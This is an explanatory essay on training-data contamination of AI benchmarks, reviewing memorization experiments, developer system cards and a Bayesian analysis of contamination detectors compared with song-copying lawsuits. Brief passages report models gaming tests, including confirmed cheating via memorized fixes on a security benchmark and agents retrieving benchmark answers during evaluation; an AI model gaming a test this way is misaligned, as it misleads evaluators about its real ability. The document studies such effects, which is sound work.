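In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) examined how far this fall indicates contamination. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step questions from maths and physics preprints that appeared between May 2023 and June 2025, and tested eight models with cutoffs inside that period. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.19 points after the cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats 16 averages as independent although the models answered the same questions.

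The team then tested models on abstracts of such preprints with five terms blanked out. This time, accuracy fell after the cutoff. The team also made a similar comparison with multiple-choice questions about news events, taken from Wikipedia and reworded by o4-mini.

| Source and model | Change after cutoff, text taken from the source | Change after cutoff, written or reworded by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
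| Preprints, six and eight models | −0.7 to −5.3 points | +2.2 points on average |
| News, GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 points | −0.6 points |
| News, GPT-4 | −1.0 points | +2.8 points |
| News, GPT-4o-mini | −7.6 points | −5.0 points |

On LiveCodeBench, o4-mini rewrote the problem statements so that the same programs would still solve them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then no longer showed a clear fall in scores.

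Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fall in scores depends heavily on how the questions are written, and that its absence doesn't mean the training data were clean. Their last experiment supports the second point. They took 40 papers they knew were in OLMo 2's training data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the questions written by o4-mini, partly because the fill-in questions quote the paper.

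The results are weaker evidence against treating a fall in scores as a sign of exposure. The fall on LiveCodeBench disappeared after the problems were reworded, which suggests that the models had recognized the wording of the older ones. If the later problems were simply harder, the fall should have remained, unless the rewording also made them easier. But a fall on the news questions may show only that a model can't know about events after its cutoff, and the same applies to new terms in recent abstracts.

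Comparing models with different training cutoffs helps to separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty. Suppose an older model and a newer one score 50% and 60% on problems published after both cutoffs, but 50% and 75% on problems published between the two cutoffs. The newer model's lead is 15 points larger on the problems that only it could have seen. A difference in difficulty between the two sets of problems would normally have changed both models' scores.

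### Qwen2.5 and freshly generated arithmetic

Contamination can also mislead researchers comparing training methods. Several studies reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's maths scores even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. The same training barely improved Llama's. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the training was helping Qwen recall test items.

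They first gave the models the opening 60% of each problem and counted how often they completed the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

From the same incomplete problems, Qwen also produced the right final answer for 53.6% of MATH-500 but only 2.0% of LiveMathBench. It could hardly have solved problems whose endings it hadn't been given, and the contrast between the two years of AIME makes it unlikely that it is just good at guessing endings. These results are much stronger evidence of exposure than a fall in accuracy. They still don't measure how much exposure inflated its scores, since Lan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math did just as well on GSM8K practice problems with new numbers.

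Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. With just two-digit numbers and the four basic operations, there are more than 10²⁷ possible ten-step expressions, so a model has almost certainly never seen the one it gets. Qwen's accuracy fell steadily as the expressions got longer, as expected of a model that calculates. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on these problems, rewarding correct answers reliably improved its accuracy, random rewards did not, and rewarding wrong answers quickly reduced it.

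They conclude that contamination, not Qwen's strength in maths, explains the earlier gains from random rewards. That is plausible, but long sums differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from the model adapting to a chat format that had lowered its starting score. Training on one set of newly written competition problems and testing on another would be a closer comparison.

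### Unpublished calculations and open problems

Models also succeed where recitation is very unlikely or impossible. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for calculations in theoretical physics whose answers nobody could guess or look up. Some contributors took problems from their unpublished notes, but more changed the parameters of a calculation in one of their recent papers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of 50 correctly with web search and 46 without it. Each figure comes from a single run, and the 95% interval for 49 out of 50 is about 90% to almost 100%.

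Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the researchers can't rule out a leak. But the researchers first marked several of Astra's correct answers wrong because the contributors' solutions contained errors. A model that had memorized those solutions would have repeated the errors.

Memory still contributed to these results. Many of the problems need formulas from particular papers, and most models did about as well without web search, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the literature. One problem requires the four-dimensional version of a published five-dimensional result. Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 all had access to the paper containing that result. Astra solved the problem, but the other two used the paper's five-dimensional formulas without adapting them and got it wrong.

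A model can't recite the solution to an open problem, because none exists yet. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which OpenAI's AI solved in September 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a complexity theory question open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The systems may have recalled many known theorems and techniques, but they had to combine them into arguments that nobody had written before.

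Such a proof shows that a system can solve at least one very hard problem under the conditions in which it worked, but not how often the system succeeds, because people hear mostly about the successes. The proof may also come from an unreleased model with far more computing time than the one on a leaderboard. *TheoPhysEval* does give a success rate, but for well-defined physics calculations.

Neither kind of success validates a score on an old public benchmark, because a very capable system may still have seen the test. For example, one SWE-bench Verified task requires the name `edit_only`. Even a system that can prove new theorems can't deduce that name, so if it passes, it probably recalled the name or guessed it.

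The stronger a model is, the less having seen a benchmark's items can inflate its score. A model that could solve 95% of the items without exposure can gain at most 5 percentage points from it. But to establish the 95% figure, the evaluator has to test the model on new items of the same kind and difficulty. Success on a different kind of task, such as a proof in topology, can't replace that test.

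## Measuring how far exposure raised the score

An evaluator who can search the training data can estimate score inflation without writing new questions. One way is to subtract the score on the unflagged items from the score on all items. Singh and colleagues used this difference, the *estimated performance gain*, to compare matching rules.

Suppose a search flags 30% of a 1,000-item benchmark, and the model gets 90% of the flagged items and 75% of the others right. The full score is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 75 = 79.5%, so the estimated gain from exposure is 79.5 − 75 = 4.5 points. Chance could move this estimate by about 1.4 points either way.

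If f is the flagged share and A stands for accuracy, then

$$\text{estimated gain} = f\,(A_{\text{flagged}} - A_{\text{unflagged}}), \qquad \text{inflation} = f\,(A_{\text{flagged}} - u_{\text{flagged}}),$$

where u is again the accuracy without exposure. The formula for inflation assumes that the search found every exposed item. The two results are equal only if the model, without exposure, would have done as well on the flagged items as on the others. The table shows how far apart they can be when the scores are the same as in the example.

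| Situation | Estimated gain | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged items are as hard as the others | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Flagged items are easier (85% right without exposure) | 4.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Flagged items are harder (60% right without exposure) | 4.5 points | 9 points |
| The search missed 200 exposed items | 4.5 points | 10.5 points |

In the last row, 200 of the 700 unflagged items were also in the training data, and the model gets 90% of them right too. That leaves 345 right answers on the 500 items it never saw, or 69%. If all the items are equally hard, the model would have scored 69% without exposure.

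The subtraction also fails when exposure raises scores on unseen items. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, exposure to exact copies of half the mysteries raised accuracy by more than 21 points on both halves, so subtraction would put the gain at only 0.3 points.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues note in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) that Meta estimated exposure had raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag. Those gaps could also reflect a difference in difficulty between the exposed and unexposed questions, and the estimates can't separate the two causes.

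To measure how far exposure raised a score, researchers can train one model with the test items and another without them, then compare their scores. Courts have a similar problem when they decide how much an infringer owes, but they can't run that experiment, since nobody could release "Blurred Lines" again without the disputed elements to see what it would have earned.

### Planting the MATH test in the training data

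In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, and the number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162. Most earlier experiments had used multiple-choice or classification tests, but MATH requires the model to write out a solution.

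With 10 or fewer copies of the test set, the models did about as badly as with none. Scores jumped at around 100 copies, and some of the more heavily contaminated models solved nearly all of the 5,000 problems. But 100 copies is a very large amount. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 copies make up about 2% of the training text for the largest model and about 20% for the smallest.

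The researchers then made two new versions of the problems, one with new wording but the same numbers and one with new numbers but the same wording. On both versions, models that had seen up to 316 copies solved at most 0.04% of the problems, or two in 5,000. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the gains came from memorization rather than generalization.

That conclusion is fair for these models, but they had little chance of showing generalization, since the clean models also solved almost nothing. More capable models can apply an answer learned from one wording to another, as Yang and colleagues' models did after training on reworded questions.

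Schaeffer and colleagues also measured *loss*, the average surprise (−log p) of the tokens in the reference solutions, and fitted it to the amount of computation C used in training:

$$L = E + C_0\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The paper estimates it at 3.594 for clean training data. Almost every model that saw even one copy had a lower loss than this, so the paper concludes that contamination can lower loss further than unlimited computation can. That claim depends on extrapolating a curve from very small models to infinitely large ones. A loss of 3.594 means a typical probability of only about 3% per token, and it is hard to believe that no amount of training on clean text could improve on that. A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean a higher score, since models that saw a single copy still couldn't solve the problems.

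### Why long recitations break down

A setting called *temperature* controls how random a model's choice of words is. At 0, the model always writes the most probable token, while at 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. Scores in the MATH experiment held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. At 1, models trained on 1,000 copies scored as little as a fortieth of their scores at 0.

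One wrong token can ruin a recitation, so long solutions are the most likely to fail. A model with a 99% chance of getting each token right will finish a 100-token solution 37% of the time, but a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. In the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

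Real models become surer of a memorized text as they get further into it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the surprise at token t is usually close to $E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$, with values of E, A and α that depend on the model and the number of copies. The chance of reciting all T tokens is then about

$$P(T) \approx \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(E + A\,t^{-\alpha}\right)\right).$$

If E is clearly above zero, this chance shrinks exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the sum levels off, and the model can recite even a very long solution with a fixed probability. In this last case, a higher temperature can make long recitations fail again.

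A high temperature, which the researchers call a "truth serum", would be hard to use as a test because a model that works out its answers also makes more mistakes when it picks words more randomly. The clean models in this experiment scored too close to zero to show how large that effect is.

### Dilution by fresh text

Developers now usually train models on much more than 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the developers of the Chinchilla model recommended in 2022. Bordt and colleagues studied how the effect of contamination changes as the amount of clean text grows. They took questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, kept 10,000 out of the training data and inserted the rest between 4 and 144 times each. They also removed near-duplicate questions, so that seeing one wouldn't help a model answer another.

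The table gives accuracy in percent at the Chinchilla ratio.

| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies were enough to raise these scores, while 10 copies of MATH had almost no effect. The type of test probably explains much of the difference. On a multiple-choice question, the model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, whereas on MATH it has to reproduce a whole solution.

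Training on more clean text removed the advantage. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies raised the score by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio but had no measurable effect at 15 times the ratio. In another run, the researchers inserted all the copies early and then trained on five more Chinchilla amounts of clean text. By the end, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones.

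The additional text had to be new to eliminate the advantage, some of which remained when the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead. Timing also mattered, since questions spread evenly over the whole training run raised scores more than questions concentrated near the end.

Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the dilution for written solutions. Training for up to 16 times the Chinchilla amount lowered clean models' loss on MATH but raised the loss of heavily contaminated models.

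Bordt and colleagues also inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of a larger model, OLMo-7B. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that increase had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. On two benchmarks the model no longer did measurably better than before the insertion, and on HellaSwag and PIQA about 2 points remained. A version with about a sixth of the parameters forgot as much after training on about a sixth of the text, so the rate of forgetting was the same relative to model size.

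They then used the mathematics of training to estimate forgetting in models too expensive to retrain. Many developers use *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate (which sets the size of step i) and λ the decay setting, the share of an update from step $t_1$ that remains at step $t_2$ is

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda).$$

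With a learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In their small model, the effect of the test questions faded faster than this formula predicts. They infer that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

This is weak reassurance about Llama 3 405B, since the other 90% of its data may still affect it. The model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 37 per parameter, which is less than twice the Chinchilla ratio. At twice the Chinchilla ratio, 12 copies still raised the small model's score by 18 points. The researchers also acknowledge that an early update can influence later training even after weight decay has removed its direct contribution.

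### Contamination that returns in later training

A model whose score is not inflated after pretraining may still have kept something useful from test questions it saw. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated versions scored much higher than the clean ones at first, but about the same by the end.

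The researchers then trained both versions on clean practice problems, using either worked solutions (*supervised fine-tuning*) or reinforcement learning. The gap returned after either kind of training, with the contaminated versions leading by more than 2 points in nearly every comparison, and by up to 4.

These differences are small. For a model that solves about 60% of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, chance can produce a gap of almost 4 points between two equally good versions, if their errors are independent. This calculation leaves out the variation between training runs. The gap probably isn't all noise, and the best evidence for this is that it appeared in most of the comparisons.

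Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on two benchmarks they had not planted, GSMPlus for maths and HumanEval for programming. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated versions had an advantage only on the planted tests. After reinforcement learning, they also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on the other two. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning turned leaked items into more general ability. The HumanEval result is better evidence for this than the GSMPlus result, because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems and a model may benefit from having seen the originals.

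The fine-tuning results seem to conflict with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, but the amounts of contamination differed. Schaeffer and colleagues' heavily contaminated models got worse at predicting the MATH test solutions after training on MATH's practice problems. Models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test improved, those that had seen 10 stayed level, and those that had seen more got worse. Most of the models also got better at predicting solutions to problems with changed numbers, so they were learning some maths while they forgot the test. A test score that falls after fine-tuning can therefore mean that the model is recalling less of the test.

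Evaluators should measure inflation in the finished model. A developer who checks only after pretraining may conclude that the leaked items did no harm, but later training on entirely clean data may bring their effect back.

### Two adapters with opposite halves of the answers

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026, not the Singh who compared matching rules) used a different design to rule out differences in difficulty. The experiment has 2,048 new programming tasks, each with a code name and four possible values to insert into a program. The right value is arbitrary, so a model that hasn't seen it can only guess.

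Singh trained two *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters added to an existing model, for each combination of model and programming language. Adapter A saw the answers to one half of the tasks, and adapter B saw the answers to the other half. Each task therefore has a result from an adapter that saw its answer and one from an adapter that didn't. The effect of exposure is the average difference,

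$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(A_j^{\text{exposed}} - A_j^{\text{unexposed}}\right),$$

where $A_j$ is the accuracy over 16 attempts at task j. A task's difficulty can't affect the comparison because it is the same on both sides.

| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect | Effect on reworded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 points | +3.2 points |
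| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 points | +7.5 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 points | +10.3 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 points | +4.1 points |

Exposure also raised scores by 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh changed the names and structure of the data or the programming functions. This is consistent with the collapse on reworded MATH problems, because in *LeakScale* the model has to recall only one value linked to a code name, and rewording the task doesn't change that link.

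The experiment shows that exposure caused the higher scores, but the sizes of the increases are a poor guide to its effect on ordinary benchmarks. Each answer appeared 64 times in training, and Singh applied the adapters at less than half strength, with settings that differed between models. Nobody can work out the answers, so the experiment also can't show how much exposure adds when a model could have solved the problem itself.

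### From small models to frontier models

A larger model learns more from each copy of a test question, so exposure raises its score more. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues with 7 billion tokens of training text, four copies of each question raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20. More training text dilutes the copies, but the OLMo comparison suggests that a larger model also needs more text to forget them. When the researchers increased model size and text together, the gain from four copies grew from 6 points to about 16 and then levelled off.

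Frontier models can also solve many items on older benchmarks without having seen them, so recall raises their scores less. But copies of a popular test are scattered across the web, and a developer who mixes web pages at random will spread them over the whole training run. This pattern had the largest effect in the small models. When items enter during a late stage, the model may see little new text after them, as with the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

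The small experiments are therefore good evidence that more copies increase score inflation and that fresh text reduces it. They don't show how many points a given number of copies would add to a frontier model's score. Schaeffer and colleagues write that their thresholds may shift at larger scale, where contamination would interact with real reasoning ability.

### What Anthropic measured in Claude Mythos Preview

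Training a frontier model a second time without the test items would be extremely expensive, so developers mostly compare flagged and unflagged items instead. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a detailed example covering three versions of SWE-bench. OpenAI's audit had already found signs of recall on one of them, SWE-bench Verified.

Anthropic had a Claude model compare every submitted fix with the reference fix and estimate the probability that the submitted fix was memorized. It looked for signs such as identical comments, or identical code where other solutions were possible, and disregarded similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also checked for copied comments. If any attempt by any of the compared models looked memorized, Anthropic removed the problem for all of them.

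Anthropic then recalculated the scores at every threshold from strict to lenient. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over Claude Opus 4.6 throughout, though the results became unstable once fewer than about 30 problems remained. At a threshold of 0.7, which removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Lead at the 0.7 threshold |
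|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points | at least 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points | at least 20.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points | at least 6.0 |

Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement, and cites similar gains on private tests. This is convincing for most of the lead, but it doesn't show how much memorization inflates the 93.9% score, because the lead would be the same if memorization raised both models' scores equally. The auditor would also miss cases where a model remembers how a problem was solved but writes the fix in its own way.

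All three benchmarks showed some signs of memorization. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out and tested a solution, then seemed to recall the reference fix and reproduced its helper functions exactly. Like the exposed and able model in the baker's example, it could solve the problem without the memorized answer, so its score on that problem wasn't inflated. Its score on other problems may have been. As Anthropic put the flagged problems back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed level, which suggests that it had memorized some hard problems that the older models couldn't solve.

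Anthropic found that its training data contained most of the questions and answers from CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts from scientific papers. Staff changed 100 items by hand, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the changed items than on the originals. Anthropic infers that contamination is unlikely to have meaningfully raised Mythos Preview's score.

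If models from three companies all do better on the new items, those items may be easier, which would hide inflation in the original scores. If results on the two versions are independent, chance can also shift the difference by almost 10 points either way, given only 100 items and Mythos Preview's accuracy. The comparison makes a very large effect unlikely but can't rule out an effect of a few points.

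Anthropic left out a third benchmark, MMMU-Pro. Many of its images were in the training data, and too few of its questions could be changed without altering their difficulty. Omitting the score was reasonable, since Anthropic had no good way to estimate how much exposure had raised it.

### What the later system cards include

Anthropic's later cards from 2026 give less detail. In June, Anthropic referred readers to the Mythos Preview analysis for its memorization screening of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave no new results by threshold. The July card for Claude Opus 5 reports 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified without a memorization analysis. It also reports 68.8% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that its designers wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap between the scores isn't an estimate of inflation.

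The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 no longer includes SWE-bench Verified. In it, Anthropic says it can't rule out contamination on ArXivMath, a set of questions from recent maths preprints, because the June 2026 problems may overlap with the training data. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% on those problems without tools. Opus 5, which has a knowledge cutoff in May, had scored 90.8% on the same 49 problems, so any advantage from exposure was probably small.

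An outside test suggests that the analysis is worth repeating for each model. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that required safe code and confirmed cheating on 38 of them. Nearly all of these cases involved fixes the model had memorized from its training data. If the model passed all 38 tasks and would otherwise have failed them, recall added 19 percentage points to its score. The real figure is probably lower, because a strong model could have solved some of them without recall.

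### Answers found during the test

Models that work as agents can search the web and sometimes find a benchmark's answers while taking the test. This raises the score even if the answers were not in the training data, so an evaluator should count it separately from recall. Blocking a website can prevent this kind of search, but it doesn't affect answers the model has already memorized.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, Anthropic blocks sources known to discuss the test and has another Claude model review the transcripts. If the reviewer flags an answer as retrieved from such a source and Anthropic confirms it, the answer counts as wrong. This keeps the model from getting credit for an answer it looked up, but may underestimate its ability, since it might have answered correctly without the source.

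Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 card's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, after improved checks flagged 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved 8. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a drop of 0.24 points. Counting all 11 as wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points.

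## Deciding what a positive finding is worth, and reporting it

When a search or a recall test flags a test item, the evaluator still has to estimate how likely the flag is to be correct. That depends partly on the *base rate*, which is how common contamination is among the items being tested. In song disputes, the base rate is how common copying is. Buccafusco and Tushnet (2023), in *Of Bass Notes and Base Rates*, argue that nobody knows this rate, though musicologists testify as if they do.

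### The flour barrel

An expert who says that two songs are too alike for coincidence is usually confusing two probabilities. A songwriter who copies a tune will very probably produce a similar song, but it doesn't follow that similar songs were very probably copied, because songs also resemble each other by coincidence or because both draw on older music.

Buccafusco and Tushnet illustrate the difference with a puzzle that researchers gave to judges. It is based on an English case of 1863 in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man's head. Suppose a barrel breaks loose 90% of the time when workers handle it carelessly and 1% of the time when they handle it properly, and that they handle 99.9% of barrels properly. Of 100,000 barrels, they handle 100 carelessly, and 90 of those break loose. They handle the other 99,900 properly, and 999 of those break loose. The chance that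 a loose barrel is due to carelessness is therefore 90 in 1,089, or 8.3%. About 40% of the judges chose an answer between 76% and 100%.

If the workers handle only 99% of barrels properly, carelessness accounts for 900 of the 1,890 loose barrels, or 47.6%. The rate of carelessness rose by less than one percentage point, but the chance that carelessness explains a loose barrel went from unlikely to nearly even.

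For songs, let C stand for copying and S for the similarity that the expert found. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(\text{not } C \mid S)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(S \mid C)}{P(S \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds of copying before anyone compares the songs. The second is how many times more likely the similarity is if the songwriter copied than if they didn't. In both versions of the barrel puzzle, the second fraction is 90.

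### What an expert would need to know about six shared notes

Suppose two songs share a sequence of six notes. Buccafusco and Tushnet argue that an expert would need to know how often two songs share a sequence of that kind before saying how likely copying is. The count would have to cover every comparable sequence in the genre, not just these six notes, because the expert's claim is that a likeness of this *size* points to copying.

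The expert would also need to know how many of those likenesses come from copying. Songwriting credits for borrowed melodies could give a rough idea, but songwriters sometimes grant them to settle a dispute while denying that they copied. One large study of musical influence, discussed by Buccafusco and Tushnet, compared themes from 6,352 classical works and found that students' music resembled their own teachers' music more than other teachers'. Streaming services now receive as many as 120,000 new tracks a day.

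Plaintiffs also sue over hits rather than songs chosen at random, and anyone with a catalogue of old songs can search it for the one that sounds most like a given hit. A reviewer of the article for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, recalls a musicologist who opened a talk by playing a famous track and then an obscure earlier one that sounded like it. The audience was meant to conclude that the star had copied, but the speaker didn't say how many tracks they had gone through to find the pair.

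Buccafusco and Tushnet would let experts describe similarities and say how rare the shared elements are, but not how probable copying is, which is close to Yen's proposal. I think this is the right division, because rarity bears on the second fraction in the formula, and a jury can form its own view of the first from the evidence of access. One objection is that circumstantial evidence can be overwhelming. They reply that no expert is needed in such cases, since anyone can see that a second hairline on a mannequin is a sign of copying. Experts testify about partial likenesses, where coincidence is a serious possibility.

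### 68.7 billion melodies

The number of possible melodies seems to make coincidence unlikely. Two musicians and programmers, Noah Rubin and the copyright lawyer Damien Riehl, wrote software that generated every 12-note melody from a set of 8 pitches, a total of 8¹², or 68,719,476,736. According to Input, the program produced 300,000 melodies a second, and at that rate it could finish in under three days. They put the melodies in the public domain to help songwriters accused of copying. *All the Music*, on Riehl's site, gives the current total as 471 billion.

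If all the 12-note melodies were equally likely, the chance that two songwriters would write the same one would be 1 in 68.7 billion. But a large set of songs contains far more pairs than songs, so with about 309,000 melodies there is a 50% chance that at least two are identical. Streaming services can receive that many tracks in three days.

Real melodies also cluster in a small part of that space. Riehl and Rubin's collection includes a melody that repeats one note twelve times and others that leap up or down an octave at every note, which hardly anyone would write. Singers prefer small steps, and certain notes usually follow certain others. In the pop database that Pendzich and Müllensiefen used, 85% of songs contained a repeated note followed by a step down.

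If each note has only three likely successors instead of eight, the number of likely 12-note melodies falls to 8 × 3¹¹, or about 1.4 million, and around 1,400 songs are enough for an even chance that two of them share a melody.

The effect is larger for six notes. A melody of 100 notes contains 95 overlapping six-note sequences, so two such melodies give 9,025 pairs to compare. If all 262,144 possible sequences were equally likely, two unrelated melodies would share one only about 3% of the time. If only three notes could follow any given note, there would be just 1,944 sequences, and unrelated melodies would match in four or five places on average. I made up the figure of three, and requiring the rhythm and chords to match as well would make coincidences rarer. But an expert who hasn't measured how songwriters choose notes can't tell which calculation is closer to the truth.

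Coincidence is less of a problem with long test questions than with melodies. Riehl remarks that identical melodies turn up more easily than identical paragraphs by two authors. When a question is short or built from stock phrases, a match is more likely to be a coincidence, as it is with melodies.

### The same arithmetic for a contamination detector

Take a detector that flags 90% of contaminated items and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If b is the share of items that are contaminated, s the detector's hit rate and f its false positive rate, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged item really is contaminated:

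$$P(\text{contaminated} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

The table applies this to two benchmarks of 1,000 items each.

| | 2% contaminated | 30% contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated items | 20 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 18 | 270 |
| Clean items | 980 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 49 | 35 |
| Flags that are right | 18 of 67 (27%) | 270 of 305 (89%) |

On the first benchmark, an evaluator who calls every flagged item contaminated is wrong about nearly three quarters of them. Deleting the flagged items would remove 18 contaminated items and 49 clean ones.

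Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of seen and unseen texts, as Shi and colleagues did with 394 Wikipedia articles of each kind. On such a set, 95% of this detector's flags would be right, and a reader could easily assume it is that accurate everywhere. Buccafusco and Tushnet describe the same mistake in a trademark case, *Pharmacia v. Alcon*. Pharmacia's expert built a model to predict which drug names people confuse, using 1,127 pairs of names known to have caused errors and 1,127 that had not. The model caught over 93% of the error pairs. But there were more than 235 million possible pairs, almost none of them ever confused, so over 99% of the pairs it flagged would have been false alarms.

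An evaluator has one advantage over the expert in a song dispute. Someone who tests a whole benchmark can estimate the base rate from the number of flags. If q is the share of items flagged, then

$$b = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

With 67 flags in 1,000, this gives (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85, or 2%. With 305 flags, it gives 30%. Both estimates depend on an accurate f. If the false positive rate were actually 6.7%, a completely clean benchmark would produce the same 67 flags.

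### Measuring false alarms on new items

The evaluator can estimate f by running the detector on items written after the model's training cutoff. The model can't have seen them, so every flag is a false alarm. If the detector flags 10 of 200 such items, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 9%. That interval is too wide to be useful on the first benchmark. If f is 3%, the 67 flags would mean that about 4% of the items are contaminated, but if f is 9%, we would expect more than 67 flags from false alarms alone.

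With 2,000 new items and 100 false alarms, the interval narrows to between 4% and 6%. Even then, the number of clean items the detector flags varies by chance, so the number of contaminated items could be anywhere from almost none to about 40. On the second benchmark, with 305 flags, this uncertainty hardly matters.

The new items have to resemble the old ones in subject, format and difficulty. A detector that relies on token probabilities will flag fewer new items than old items that weren't in the training data, because the model gives recent names and terms low probability. This makes the measured f too low and the contamination estimate too high. The problem is smaller for a search of the training data, though a new item that uses old stock phrases will still match.

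Unreleased items that the designers wrote at the same time as the public ones would be a better control. If the designers chose at random which items to publish, the two groups differ only by chance and by whether models could have trained on them.

The hit rate s must be measured separately. A developer can plant copies of some texts in the training data and count how many the search finds. The planted copies need to include reworded ones if the result is to cover rewording. An outsider can use practice problems that a developer says it trained on, although models may have seen those more often than a leaked test item.

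A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second detector with the same error rates also flags an item on the first benchmark, and the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the item is contaminated rises from 27% to 87%. But if both respond to stock phrases, the second flag may add almost no evidence.

### What known exposure adds

Finding a test item in a model's training data makes it more likely that the model will recall the answer. Suppose a recall test has the same error rates as the detector above, and that models recall 30% of the items found in their training data but only 2% of the rest. A positive result is then correct 89% of the time for an item that the search found, and 27% of the time for one that it didn't. The evaluator is therefore right to trust a positive result more when the search found the item. Similarly, evidence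 that a songwriter had access to an earlier song makes a modest likeness between the two songs more likely to be the result of copying, although the old inverse ratio rule gave access too much weight.

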